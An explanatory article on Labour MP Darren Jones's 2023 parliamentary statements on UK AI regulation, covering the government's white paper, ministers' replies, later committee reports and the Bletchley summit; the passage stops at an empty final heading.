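# Darren Jones's parliamentary statements on how the UK should regulate artificial intelligence

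## Who is Darren Jones, and what government plan was he responding to?

Darren Jones is a British Labour politician, born in Bristol in 1986, who has been the MP for Bristol North West since June 2017. Most of his statements in the House of Commons about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) date from April to June 2023, when the Conservatives were in government under Rishi Sunak. Jones then chaired the business select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that questions witnesses and reports on the department's work. Ministers had just set out a plan to leave AI to existing regulators, without a new Act of Parliament for the time being. Jones shared their wish to encourage innovation but found the plan incomplete. The main source for his words is Hansard, the official report of what MPs and peers say in the UK Parliament.

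### Jones's career and why his position mattered

Jones was a technology lawyer before he became an MP. He took a first degree in human bioscience at Plymouth, then studied law, qualified as a solicitor and worked at the firm Womble Bond Dickinson. He later became an in-house lawyer at the telecommunications company BT, where he advised on data privacy, cyber-security, telecommunications and consumer law. The UK had no Act specifically for AI in 2023, so many of the rules that applied to AI systems came from fields like these.

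Jones sat on the Science and Technology Committee from 2017 to 2020. He founded and chaired the Interparliamentary Forum on Emerging Technologies, a network of legislators from different countries, and in 2021 he sat on the committee that examined the draft Online Safety Bill. That year he also steered his own bill into law, the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. It gave the regulator its first statutory powers, so that it could hold private laboratories serving the police to quality standards. Two years later, ministers faced a similar question about AI on a larger scale, which was whether regulators could do their job with guidance alone.

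Jones chaired the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee from May 2020 until 4 September 2023. The committee was renamed Business and Trade during 2023, so both names appear in records from that spring. AI was not obviously within its remit, because Sunak had given AI policy to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023, and a different committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Greg Clark, shadowed that department. But Jones told the Commons on 17 April that his committee had "whole-of-Government scrutiny powers in relation to good regulation", which gave him another claim to the topic (Parallel Parliament, *4 Darren Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). On 29 June the Deputy Speaker, Sir Roger Gale, confused the two committees' remits and called Jones to speak as chair of "the AI Committee". Jones replied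 that he would be interested in serving on one if it existed (Hansard, 2023).

As a select committee chair, Jones spoke for himself in the chamber. His words did not commit his party or the committee, whose members agree their conclusions in reports. A frontbencher, meaning a minister or an opposition spokesperson, has to defend the line that colleagues have agreed, and would normally have to resign to attack it. Jones had more freedom, but he was still a Labour MP under a party whip. The division lists in Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2023) for 22 May record him voting with Labour against the government on a strikes bill, less than an hour before he opened his own debate on AI.

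Committee chairs also work across party lines more easily than frontbenchers do. On 3 May, Clark said Jones agreed with him that Britain should lead on international AI standards, as recorded in the reproduced Hansard text *Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023).

This period ended on 4 September 2023, when Jones joined the shadow cabinet as Labour's spokesman on public spending, two months before the government hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. After Labour won the July 2024 election, he became Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, and also led the Treasury's work on the digital transformation of public services. In September 2025 he became Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior ministerial post in the Cabinet Office.

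Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, dismissed him in July 2026. That September, Jones told LabourList (2026) that he was "very happy being a backbencher for a bit" and meant to stay on as an MP. Anything he said on AI between September 2023 and July 2026 therefore primarily stated his party's or government's position. His 2023 speeches are better evidence of his own views.

### The white paper of March 2023

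Jones was responding to the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A white paper sets out a British government's policy, often before it brings in a bill. The science department published this one on 29 March 2023 with a foreword by Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, and invited responses, so the plan was still open to change. Donelan went on maternity leave soon afterwards, so her stand-in, Chloe Smith, and a junior minister, Paul Scully, gave most of the answers when Jones raised AI in May.

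The government started from a complaint that it had heard from industry. AI is a general-purpose technology, and its uses cut across the remits of many regulators, each with its own body of law. Firms found the resulting patchwork uncertain and inconsistent. Ministers feared that customers and businesses would lose confidence in AI if nothing tied the pieces together, and they proposed to do so with five principles for every sector of the economy:

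- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand misuse or attack.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and how an organisation is using AI, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or produce unfair outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system.
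- Contestability and redress: a person whom an AI decision harms should have some way to challenge it.

Ministers planned to issue these principles to existing regulators rather than apply them themselves. These regulators, such as the Competition and Markets Authority, already oversee a sector or a field of law. Each would work out what fairness or transparency required in its own area, and would regulate how organisations used AI rather than the technology itself. In the foreword, Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which carries very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. A rule for chatbots in general would have to treat the two uses alike, whereas a health regulator can concentrate on the medical one.

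Separate regulators may contradict one another, or each may assume that a problem belongs to somebody else. In a policy paper of 2022 the government had proposed only a small co-ordinating layer to deal with this, and many of those who responded wanted a good deal more. The white paper accordingly gave several central functions to a team inside government. The team would:

- monitor whether the framework was working;
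- assess AI risks across the whole economy;
- look ahead for new developments and for gaps between regulators;
- support testbeds and "sandboxes", in which firms try out new products with regulators' help;
- inform businesses and the public;
- keep the British approach compatible with those of other countries.

It would not replace the regulators or duplicate their work, and the government ruled out creating a new AI regulator.

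The plan imposed no new legal obligations at first. "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation," Donelan wrote. A regulator could have ignored the five principles without breaking any law, but it would still have had to enforce existing statutes, and companies using AI would still have had to obey them.

After an initial period, and when Parliament had time, the government expected to place a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators under such a duty must give the principles real consideration, but may still decide that something else matters more in a particular case. This suited ministers, who wanted to strengthen the regulators' mandate while letting them use their own judgement. But if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well enough without a law, the government would not introduce the duty. The duty would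 have applied to regulators, but not to the companies that build or use AI.

Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, a written account for the Commons, linked the plan to the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, which was already under way. Among other changes, the bill would rewrite article 22 of the UK's data protection rules, which covers automated decision-making, meaning decisions about a person that a computer system makes with no meaningful human involvement. The article had worked as a general prohibition on such decisions, and the bill would recast it as a right to certain safeguards. Ministers were therefore holding off on a general AI law while amending one of the few provisions that already applied directly to AI, and Jones drew attention to this.

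### The case for the government's design

The best argument for waiting to legislate was how quickly the technology was changing. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the white paper came out, and Donelan pointed to the sudden growth in public awareness of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. An Act can take a year or more to pass, and amending it takes another Act. Ministers can revise non-statutory principles much faster, and can still legislate later, once they know which problems are real. Donelan described the approach as testing and learning, with more intervention to follow if the evidence justified it.

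Donelan also contrasted her plan with "rigid approaches taken elsewhere", which she thought would stifle innovation and burden small businesses most. She was clearly referring to the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act at the time. She also relied on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who had concluded that Britain had only a short time to become a leader in developing foundational AI. On this view, a slow or burdensome law would do lasting damage, even if a better one later replaced it.

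Ministers still saw a case for regulation. They accepted that irresponsible uses of AI could harm people's physical and mental health and undermine human rights, and argued that the public would not adopt a technology it did not trust. Donelan placed the framework between the rigid approach and the view that government need not intervene at all.

Matt Warman, a Conservative MP who had once held part of the AI brief as a minister, pointed out in the debate of 29 June that an employer who discriminates in hiring already breaks the law, whether or not software did the sifting. He said Parliament should not waste time legislating for this again. He compared AI with upskirting, the taking of photographs under a person's clothes. Voyeurism was already illegal, but a new technology had opened a loophole, which MPs closed. Warman wanted the government to look urgently for similar loopholes in AI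 and to rely on broad principles elsewhere, because legislators who try to address each new use will never catch up. But he said the use of AI to hire and fire was much more in need of some kind of regulation, and he described warehouses that collect so much data on their staff's temperature and movements that a company might infer who is pregnant. Discriminating on that basis is unlawful, but it is harder to say whether the company should be collecting the data at all.

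The extent of business support for the government's view is less clear than ministers suggested. When the Scottish National Party MP Alan Brown asked on 14 June whether Smith planned to legislate, she replied that British business had welcomed the flexible approach, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023). The white paper also reports praise from industry. These are the government's accounts of its own consultations, and the white paper also mentions regulators, firms and academics who had asked for further measures to help enforce the framework.

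The government had identified a lack of cross-cutting regulation as the problem, but it proposed cross-cutting principles that nobody had a legal duty to apply. The principles could still have worked if regulators had the will, powers and staff to act on them. Jones doubted that most regulators had the capacity.

### The four occasions on which he spoke

Jones made his points in four Commons settings, which give a backbencher very different amounts of room:

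- **17 April 2023.** The second reading of the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, which Hansard (2023) reports at length. A second reading is the debate on a bill's general purpose, before a committee goes through it line by line. Jones gave a speech on the bill as a whole, and AI was one part of it.
- **3 May 2023.** Oral questions to the science department, which Hansard (2023) lists under the title "Artificial Intelligence Technologies: Regulation". MPs submit such questions some days ahead, and the Speaker then lets others follow up. The Conservative MP Tim Loughton had put down the question on AI; Jones asked one follow-up, and Smith answered it.
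- **22 May 2023.** An adjournment debate, a short debate in which one MP raises a subject and a minister replies, without a vote on the subject. Jones had secured this one himself, under the title "National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework". It was the last business in the chamber that day, as the index in Hansard (2023) confirms, and began at about ten past nine in the evening. Scully replied for the government.
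- **29 June 2023.** A general debate on AI, in time that the Backbench Business Committee had granted at Warman's request. That committee allots part of the Commons timetable to subjects that backbenchers propose. The motion stated only that the House "has considered artificial intelligence", so agreeing to it could not change policy.

Jones also asked ministers written questions. In one of them, *Misinformation* (2023), dated 15 May, he asked what assessment the science department had made of the risk deepfakes posed to future general elections. Deepfakes are video, images or audio made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

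## Why did he say existing regulators were not enough, and did he call for an AI law?

Jones thought that most existing regulators lacked the capacity and expertise to deal with AI, and that their guidance could not replace legislation. He made this case most fully in his adjournment debate of 22 May 2023. He clearly wanted Parliament to make new law, but he did not propose an AI bill and left open whether Parliament should pass a single dedicated Act or amend several existing ones.

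### Low, medium and high risk

Jones began with a short account of the technology. He sorted AI systems into four kinds by what they can do, from rule-following machines such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, up to machines aware of their own existence, which as far as he knew did not exist. He then left this scheme behind and ranked uses of AI by the harm they could do. His argument about regulation rested on the second ranking, for which he gave these examples in Hansard:

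- **Low risk:** finding things on the internet or booking a restaurant. Jones called this sort of AI "not very interesting".
- **Medium risk:** systems that can do the work of a junior solicitor or a journalist, or a student's homework. He called the effects "disruptive" and said that workers already had to accept new technology without anyone consulting them.
- **High risk:** threats to national security or human rights. He mentioned live facial recognition that wrongly identifies someone as a criminal, a language model that helps a terrorist to build a bomb, and deepfakes that interfere with an election or imitate a hostage recording of someone's children.

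The bomb is the hardest of these examples for the government's plan to deal with. The same general-purpose chatbot can book the restaurant, draft the solicitor's letter and perhaps explain how to make the bomb. Health regulators can deal with its medical advice, but no sector regulator is obviously responsible for a chatbot that helps terrorists. Jones did not make this point explicitly.

He said Parliament had to make sure that the conditions for safe, ethical and just use of AI were in place before any high-risk outcome occurred, "not in the aftermath of a tragedy or scandal". The government's plan to test and learn first is reasonable for the restaurant booking, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. But with the most serious risks, a disaster may be the first clear evidence that the rules are too weak.

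### Where he agreed with ministers and where he did not

Jones accepted much of the government's case. He "completely" agreed that Britain should not regulate so heavily that businesses went elsewhere to do research, start up or grow. He said an innovation-led approach was right and any rules had to be flexible and nimble. He cited the Online Safety Bill as a warning about how slowly Parliament legislates, saying that by the time it finishes "the world has already moved on". He had helped examine the draft bill in 2021, and two years later it was still not law.

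Ministers could have used the same example, since they saw Parliament's slowness as a reason to start without a law. Jones concluded instead that Parliament should change how it makes law.

His objection was that ministers, as he understood them, had decided that an innovation-led approach required no new legislation. Existing regulators would publish guidance instead, "some with the capacity and expertise required, but most without". He said the approach felt "incomplete", and a few sentences later that it was "not fit for purpose". He also complained that the government was loosening data protection law at the same time. (He referred to the recent publication of the UK's "AI strategy", but that document dated from 2021, and the plan he described was the white paper's.)

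Capacity and legislation are separate problems. A regulator with plenty of specialists may lack the legal power to make an AI developer hand over information, and Parliament could grant that power to a regulator with no staff able to understand the information. Jones conflated the two problems in a couple of sentences. He also offered no evidence that "most" regulators fell short, such as budgets, staff numbers or the name of a struggling regulator.

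### What he asked for

Jones told the Commons that MPs could surely innovate in how they draft laws. He said they should also secure "effective oversight" and give regulators flexibility in enforcing the rules, all "in a better way than we currently do".

Jones called for legislation, but mostly for a better method of legislating. He did not offer a draft bill, a list of duties for companies or any penalties. He also did not name a regulator to enforce the new rules or say which obligations would apply at each of his three levels of risk. It is also unclear whether by "oversight" he meant Parliament's scrutiny of regulators or the regulators' scrutiny of companies.

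Parliament can already make law more flexible. An Act can set out broad duties and powers and leave the detail to codes of practice or to secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under an existing Act. Ministers can then update the detail without a new bill. But MPs cannot normally amend secondary legislation and very rarely reject it, so this quicker method gives them less control. Jones wanted both flexibility and effective oversight, and did not say how he would balance the two.

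In the general debate on AI five weeks later, on 29 June, Jones said that the government's role was "not about legislation and regulation" but about public services, the welfare state and the social contract (text reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He probably meant that regulation would do little for people who had lost their jobs, not that AI needed no regulation, which would have been a retreat from what he had said in May. The sentence came at the end of a passage on how workers could get training, and earlier in the speech he had spoken of "getting the balance right between regulation and economic opportunity". He also told MPs that he did not have "fully formed answers" to all of his questions.

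### Did Scully answer him?

Paul Scully, the junior science minister, had twelve minutes to reply on 22 May and spent most of them on investment and international co-operation. He listed more than £2.5 billion that governments had put into AI since 2014, as well as £900 million for computing and £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He also described £30 million for courses and scholarships to widen the AI workforce, but did not mention any money for regulators.

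Near the end, Scully turned to legislation and urged Jones to "exercise caution" in saying that the government saw no need for it. Scully had a point, because Jones had made the government's position sound more final than it was. The white paper ruled out new legislation only at first, and it kept open the option of a statutory duty on regulators. But that duty would not have given any regulator more staff, and it would have added to the work of those already short-staffed.

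Scully added that the government was, for the time being, building on "layers of existing regulation" and using sandboxes to work out solutions with scientists, academics and industry. He had also mentioned assurance techniques, which organisations use to check whether their AI systems meet regulatory requirements. These might save regulators some work if companies use them honestly, but someone still has to verify the results, and sandboxes also take up regulators' time.

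Jones had asked whether the G7's agreement at Hiroshima the week before had changed the government's position on legislation. Scully talked instead about the Hiroshima Accord, a separate agreement between Britain and Japan, and about a declaration that G7 digital ministers had signed in April. He did not say whether either affected domestic law, and Jones did not intervene to press him before the House adjourned.

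Scully corrected Jones on legislation but did not answer his complaint about capacity, which was that most regulators lacked the necessary expertise. On 29 June, Scully said that the white paper's framework "draws on the expertise of regulators" and supports them in considering AI, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of his speech.

### The UKTN interview

Jones gave more detail that July, outside Parliament, in an interview with the technology news site UKTN, reported in *Government's plan to regulate AI is insufficient, says Labour's Darren Jones*. He said Sunak believed the white paper was sufficient as drafted, "but I don't think that's good enough". He repeated that most regulators lacked the capacity for the work and added that there was "no formal coordination between them". UKTN named the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition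 and Markets Authority as examples of the bodies involved, but did not quote Jones on any one regulator's failings.

The complaint about co-ordination was new. Software that monitors warehouse staff, for instance, could raise questions of safety, discrimination and privacy, which three regulators handle separately. The white paper promised a central government team to look for gaps between regulators, but ministers had published the plan only that spring.

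Jones proposed a "new regulatory design" with more co-ordination between "sufficiently resourced" regulators. He said an entirely new AI regulator might not be necessary. Ministers could do some of this without legislation, by raising a regulator's budget or telling officials to share information. They would probably need an Act to give regulators new powers over companies or to require regulators to work together. Jones did not tell UKTN which approach he had in mind, and he did not call for a dedicated AI Act in the published interview.

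He was also more critical of the European Union than he had been in the Commons in May. Then, he had compared the EU's risk-based approach to his own three levels and used it to highlight the lack of British legislation. In July he still found it "admirable" that the EU tried to anticipate and prevent risks. But he doubted that any legislator was "really able to understand the future risks", and he thought the attempt had pushed the EU into banning things such as facial recognition. (The EU was proposing to ban only some uses of facial recognition.) He said Britain had a chance to show what good regulation would look like.

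The two statements are in some tension. Jones had told MPs to put safeguards in place before the worst outcomes occurred, and had put mistaken facial recognition in his highest category of risk. It is hard to see how legislators could do as he asked if they cannot foresee the risks. He could have answered that Parliament should give regulators general powers early and let them decide the specifics as problems appear, which would fit his preference for flexible enforcement. But that approach would depend even more on the regulators, and he had said most of them were not up to the job.

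### Labour's policy in office

Jones is not known to have discussed regulators' capacity or dedicated AI legislation again in a Commons speech after June 2023. From September 2023 until July 2026 he was bound by collective responsibility. As Chief Secretary to the Treasury he oversaw the departmental budgets that fund several regulators, but there is no public evidence of what he did about their AI work. He has been free to speak for himself since leaving office, but is not yet known to have made a statement on the subject.

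The Conservatives had meanwhile partly recognised the problem. Donelan told MPs in April 2024 that the government's response to its consultation, published that February, set out how it was supporting regulators, according to Hansard text reproduced in StreetGuide's *AI* (2024). The government kept its five principles and continued to rely on existing regulators.

Labour won the general election that July, having promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in more cautious terms. The government did not introduce such a bill. A law confined to those companies would have left most everyday uses of AI to existing rules.

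For those everyday uses, Labour kept the arrangement it had inherited. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark wrote that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", and she thought expert regulators were best placed to do it, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kanishka Narayan, who took over the AI brief that September, gave much the same answer in October, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament. He pointed to the data protection, competition and equality laws that already apply to AI, and said the government was working with regulators on their "AI capability needs". He acknowledged that the most advanced systems posed distinct risks, but did not mention a bill. In May 2026 he told MPs about "robust regulation at the point of use", in a Commons answer carried by Westminster Brief.

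Jones was a minister in the government that adopted this approach, which was close to the one he had called unfit for purpose. That does not show that he had changed his mind, since ministers have to support government policy. Labour had also talked more than Scully did about regulators' capability, although an offer of support is not evidence of how much money or how many specialists a regulator received.

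Three regulators gave evidence on 4 February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that they needed more money and closer co-operation. They also warned that new statutory powers would not be enough by themselves. At least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI, but none was dedicated to it. Public bodies have an obvious interest in asking for bigger budgets, so their evidence calls for some caution. Even so, it supports both complaints Jones had made to UKTN about two and a half years earlier.

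### Two committees ask for new law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called on 14 September for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. After ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the committee found the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and no single body to co-ordinate them, so some victims could get no redress.

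They also objected that large AI companies can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This is a particular problem for regulation at the point of use. If an employer buys software that unfairly flags staff for discipline, a regulator can pursue the employer, but the employer may not know how the system works or be able to fix it. The committee wanted the law to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

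The committee saw some of the same problems with the regulators as Jones did, but its proposals go well beyond his and are not evidence of his views. It wanted a new regulator, which he had thought might be unnecessary. It also recommended banning the most dangerous uses of AI, although bans had put him off the EU's approach.

Narayan (2026), by then a minister attending Cabinet, wrote on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He said the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

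The government did take one step on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. Smith's (2026) critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. A developer could come within its scope if, for example, an energy company relied on the developer's model. Smith objected that the clause gave ministers very broad discretion and had arrived too late for Parliament to examine it properly. This objection raises the same trade-off between flexibility and oversight that Jones had not addressed in May 2023.

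Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the successor to the one Jones had chaired, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. Jones was not among its eleven members. *Guardrails for growth* concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and found that Britain had no legislative framework for it. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' goodwill. Companies do not have to give it a model before release, and if it judges a model unsafe, they can disagree and carry on.

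The committee identified ten gaps. Among other things, it wanted:

- a definition of the harms and levels of risk that society is prepared to accept;
- statutory powers to obtain access to models, and independent checks on companies' safety claims;
- controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release;
- compulsory reporting of incidents, and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
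- stronger safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which a developer cannot recall;
- clearer liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

The committee thought no single measure would be enough. It suggested combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wanted more flexible regulation that could keep up with the technology. Jones had asked for flexibility in 2023 too, but he had not proposed anything like this list of powers and duties.

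On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that he feared Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, nearly all of which come from American and Chinese companies, if it legislated alone. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials reportedly worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

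The fear about access has some basis. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, and the gap between the two figures does not show how much of the EU's 11% was due to its AI Act. Reynolds's argument also does not apply to the regulators Jones was worried about in 2023, because ministers could hire more AI specialists for the Health and Safety Executive without giving any American company a reason to withhold a model.

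## What did he want done about the most dangerous AI, and what did he say about Bletchley?

Jones wanted Britain to bring together the countries with the leading AI companies, including China if possible, to test the most advanced AI safely. His only known parliamentary intervention on the Bletchley summit was a written question about consulting civil society. In an August 2023 article, he explained what he thought the summit could achieve.

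By 2026 Reynolds was arguing that Britain could not regulate frontier AI alone. Jones had also seen the most advanced systems as an international problem, but he wanted Britain to organise the international response and change its own law at the same time.

### The April letter

Jones told the Commons on 22 May 2023 that he had written to the government at the end of April, asking ministers to play "more of a convening role" on testing the most advanced AI. He wanted them to work mainly with the United States and Canada, and with China as far as possible, because the most cutting-edge companies were in those three countries and Britain. The letter does not appear to be public, and the only known account of it is his own, in UK Parliament's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023).

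Testing of this kind usually means trying to find out, ideally before release, whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a user build a weapon. Jones did not say who would run the tests, whether companies would have to hand over their models, or what would happen to a model that failed.

Including China was the difficult part of the proposal, and Jones's qualification suggests that he knew this. If China stayed out, some of the world's most capable models would go untested, and American companies could argue that caution only helped their rivals. But testing whether a model can plan a cyber-attack also produces information about how to plan one, which governments are reluctant to share with an adversary.

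### His doubts about existing forums

At a meeting in Hiroshima a few days before the debate, G7 leaders had promised to look for gaps in how the world governs technology. They had also called for talks on generative AI, called the "Hiroshima AI process", by the end of the year. The talks were to have help from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares policies and sets standards, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), through which governments and experts work on AI research.

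Jones welcomed all this, and was a parliamentary lead in the OECD's network of legislators on AI. But he questioned whether these forums could build the "physical or digital" facilities that safe testing would require. He also doubted that they would adequately oversee what went on inside start-ups and multinational technology companies. He said that, as he understood it, Britain's contribution to the OECD and GPAI had not been good enough in recent years, though he gave no details.

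Another problem, which he did not mention, was that China belonged to none of the three bodies, so they could not have brought together the four countries in his letter.

On the day of the debate, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had called for a new intergovernmental organisation to oversee high-risk AI. Jones suggested that it would be great to have it based in Britain, but did not discuss what powers it should have. He also asked how British diplomats were working with the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, whom he expected to meet in Geneva a few weeks later.

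### UNESCO's ethics framework

Jones had worked for several years with Gabriela Ramos, an assistant director-general of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, on the agency's 2021 framework for AI ethics. He called it the first global standard on the subject. The framework is based on human rights and includes two practical tools. Countries use the readiness assessment to check whether their laws, institutions and skills are adequate for AI. Organisations use the ethical impact assessment to work out how a particular system might affect people.

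Jones described the framework as a basis for adopting AI safely and ethically, and asked what ministers had done to implement it. Jim Shannon, a Democratic Unionist MP, intervened to urge ministers to talk to UNESCO so that the AI used in British industry would be assessed for harms and vulnerability to attack. Jones agreed, and warned that AI systems could create new cyber-risks that even the people who built them might not fully understand.

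The framework has limits as an answer to the most dangerous AI. It is a recommendation, which countries can ignore without breaking international law. Jones said that all 193 members of the United Nations had adopted it, but the 193 were members of UNESCO, which the United States had left and did not rejoin until July 2023. He did not present the framework as sufficient, and said the speed of innovation also called for more co-ordination between governments and a faster way of making law in the UK.

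### Scully's reply on international work

Scully agreed that governments had to deal with the risks internationally, and listed many British efforts. Britain and the United States had held the first meeting of a technology dialogue in January and planned joint work on technical standards. Britain was also helping to negotiate a convention on AI at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. He at least partly answered the complaint about Britain's contribution to GPAI by citing £1.2 million for a project on data for net zero and an earlier £1 million for research on data justice.

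His answer on UNESCO was weaker. He said Britain had been active in drafting the recommendation and that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had supported work on the tools. He gave examples of British policy that aligned with UNESCO's values: the Council of Europe talks, the AI conversion courses and the net zero project. Ministers could have pursued all three without the framework. He did not say whether Britain had used either of UNESCO's assessments.

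Scully did not mention Jones's letter, China, Canada or shared testing facilities. The most relevant item in his speech was the taskforce on foundation models, which he said would help ensure that Britain led in the safety and reliability of those models. That taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November.

### Deepfakes and elections

Jones put election deepfakes in his highest category of risk and pursued them more persistently than any other AI danger. On 3 May, the day before local elections in England, he asked Chloe Smith what her department was doing to protect "the integrity of our democratic processes" from fake videos, images and audio.

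Smith answered that electoral law already dealt with offences such as false statements by candidates, that regulators in different sectors would apply guidance on AI, and that a central function in government would look for risks and respond to them flexibly. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies* reproduces these answers.

The first answer was the most concrete, but the law was less helpful than Smith suggested. The main offence, in section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, covers false statements by anyone about a candidate's personal character or conduct. The fact-checking charity Full Fact notes that Parliament drafted it in the age of printed leaflets and that it does not explicitly cover synthetic audio or video. It might also not cover a fake clip in which a candidate announces an unpopular policy, because the clip may not concern personal conduct.

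Jones followed up on 15 May with a written question about deepfakes and general elections. Scully replied a week later, on the day of the adjournment debate. His answer in *Misinformation* described regular meetings with social media companies and a Counter Disinformation Unit that responded to periods of acute risk. It also described a new offence of foreign interference in the National Security Bill. The Online Safety Bill would require platforms to act against such interference, including manipulated images and recordings.

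These were real measures, but Jones had asked for an assessment of the risk and did not get one. The foreign interference offence would not cover a British activist who made a deepfake without any link to a foreign state.

He returned to the subject that evening and said he was grateful for the answer but still waiting for a letter from the Secretary of State. He told MPs that he had briefly been fooled by a fake picture of the Pope in a white puffer jacket while scrolling through Twitter. He argued that deepfakes do not have to be very good, because many people glance at an image, register that something has happened and move on. The United States and the EU also had elections due in 2024. Jones invited Scully to say more, but Scully did not mention deepfakes in his reply.

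Ministers were still relying on existing offences three years later. According to UK Parliament's *Elections* (2026), Samantha Dixon, a junior minister, said in April 2026 that the Online Safety Act required platforms to tackle digital impersonation where it amounted to an existing offence, including making false statements about a candidate's character. It is still unclear how far that offence covers deepfakes. Full Fact reports that the Electoral Commission and a Speaker's Conference on the security of MPs, candidates and elections have both called for Parliament to update the offence.

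### What he said about the summit

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, about two weeks after the adjournment debate. It aimed to get governments, technology companies and researchers to agree on how to assess and monitor the most serious risks from AI, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*.

IFET, the forum of legislators that Jones founded, reports in *Parliamentary Debate on AI Regulation & UNESCO's AI Ethics* that he called on 22 May for Britain to host a global summit on AI safety. But the Hansard text doesn't contain this request. IFET was probably paraphrasing his call for a convening role, or his hope that a new organisation would be based in Britain.

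Jones did not mention the summit in his Commons speech of 29 June. On 17 July he asked in writing what consultation the science department had held with civil society about the summit. Scully replied on 25 July that the department had engaged widely on the white paper and was taking the same approach to the summit, according to the copy of his answer on StreetGuide. Scully did not name any group that ministers had consulted about the summit.

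Jones said more about the most dangerous AI outside Parliament. In a Guardian interview published on 4 July 2023, *‘We have to flip the AI debate towards hope’*, he argued that governments could manage catastrophic risks relatively easily if they had the political will. He said only a few technology giants had the enormous computing power needed for the most advanced AI, so governments knew whom to watch. He suggested sharing information, collaborating and "maybe a bit about licensing access to these very sophisticated computers".

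This was the closest he came to proposing a specific control on dangerous AI. Large computing centres are expensive and hard to hide, which makes them easier to regulate than software. But a licence to train a model does not control what people later do with copies of it, and a model that needs the resources of a very large company one year may need far less a few years later. Most of the relevant companies were American, so Britain could not have run an effective licensing system alone.

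Jones acknowledged that last difficulty in August. In UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), he divided safety concerns into economic risk and national security, and split national security into military and civil risk. He saw little hope of consensus on military AI. UN talks on autonomous weapons had stalled, and he pointed out that Britain itself had blocked them at times. He thought China should attend the summit, even though its presence would take military questions off the agenda.

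He was no more hopeful about a global regulator with enforcement powers. He wrote that the Americans would not accept one "that can tell US businesses what to do", especially if they feared that China would do as it liked, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones* (2023). He instead proposed a "club of the most advanced AI nations", modelled on the G7, which would also invite China and technology companies. At a minimum, he expected the summit to agree on this.

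In May, Jones had worried that existing forums would not oversee companies adequately. A club without enforcement powers would have had much the same weakness, although it would have included China. He had apparently concluded that the United States would accept nothing stronger.

By the time the Bletchley summit met, Jones was in the shadow cabinet, and Labour's comments on the summit came from its technology team. PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* reported a complaint by Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow technology minister, that the government had not informed Labour of its plans. Her colleague Peter Kyle told the New Statesman that the United States and the EU had moved ahead of Sunak on "real safeguards".

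### What Bletchley delivered

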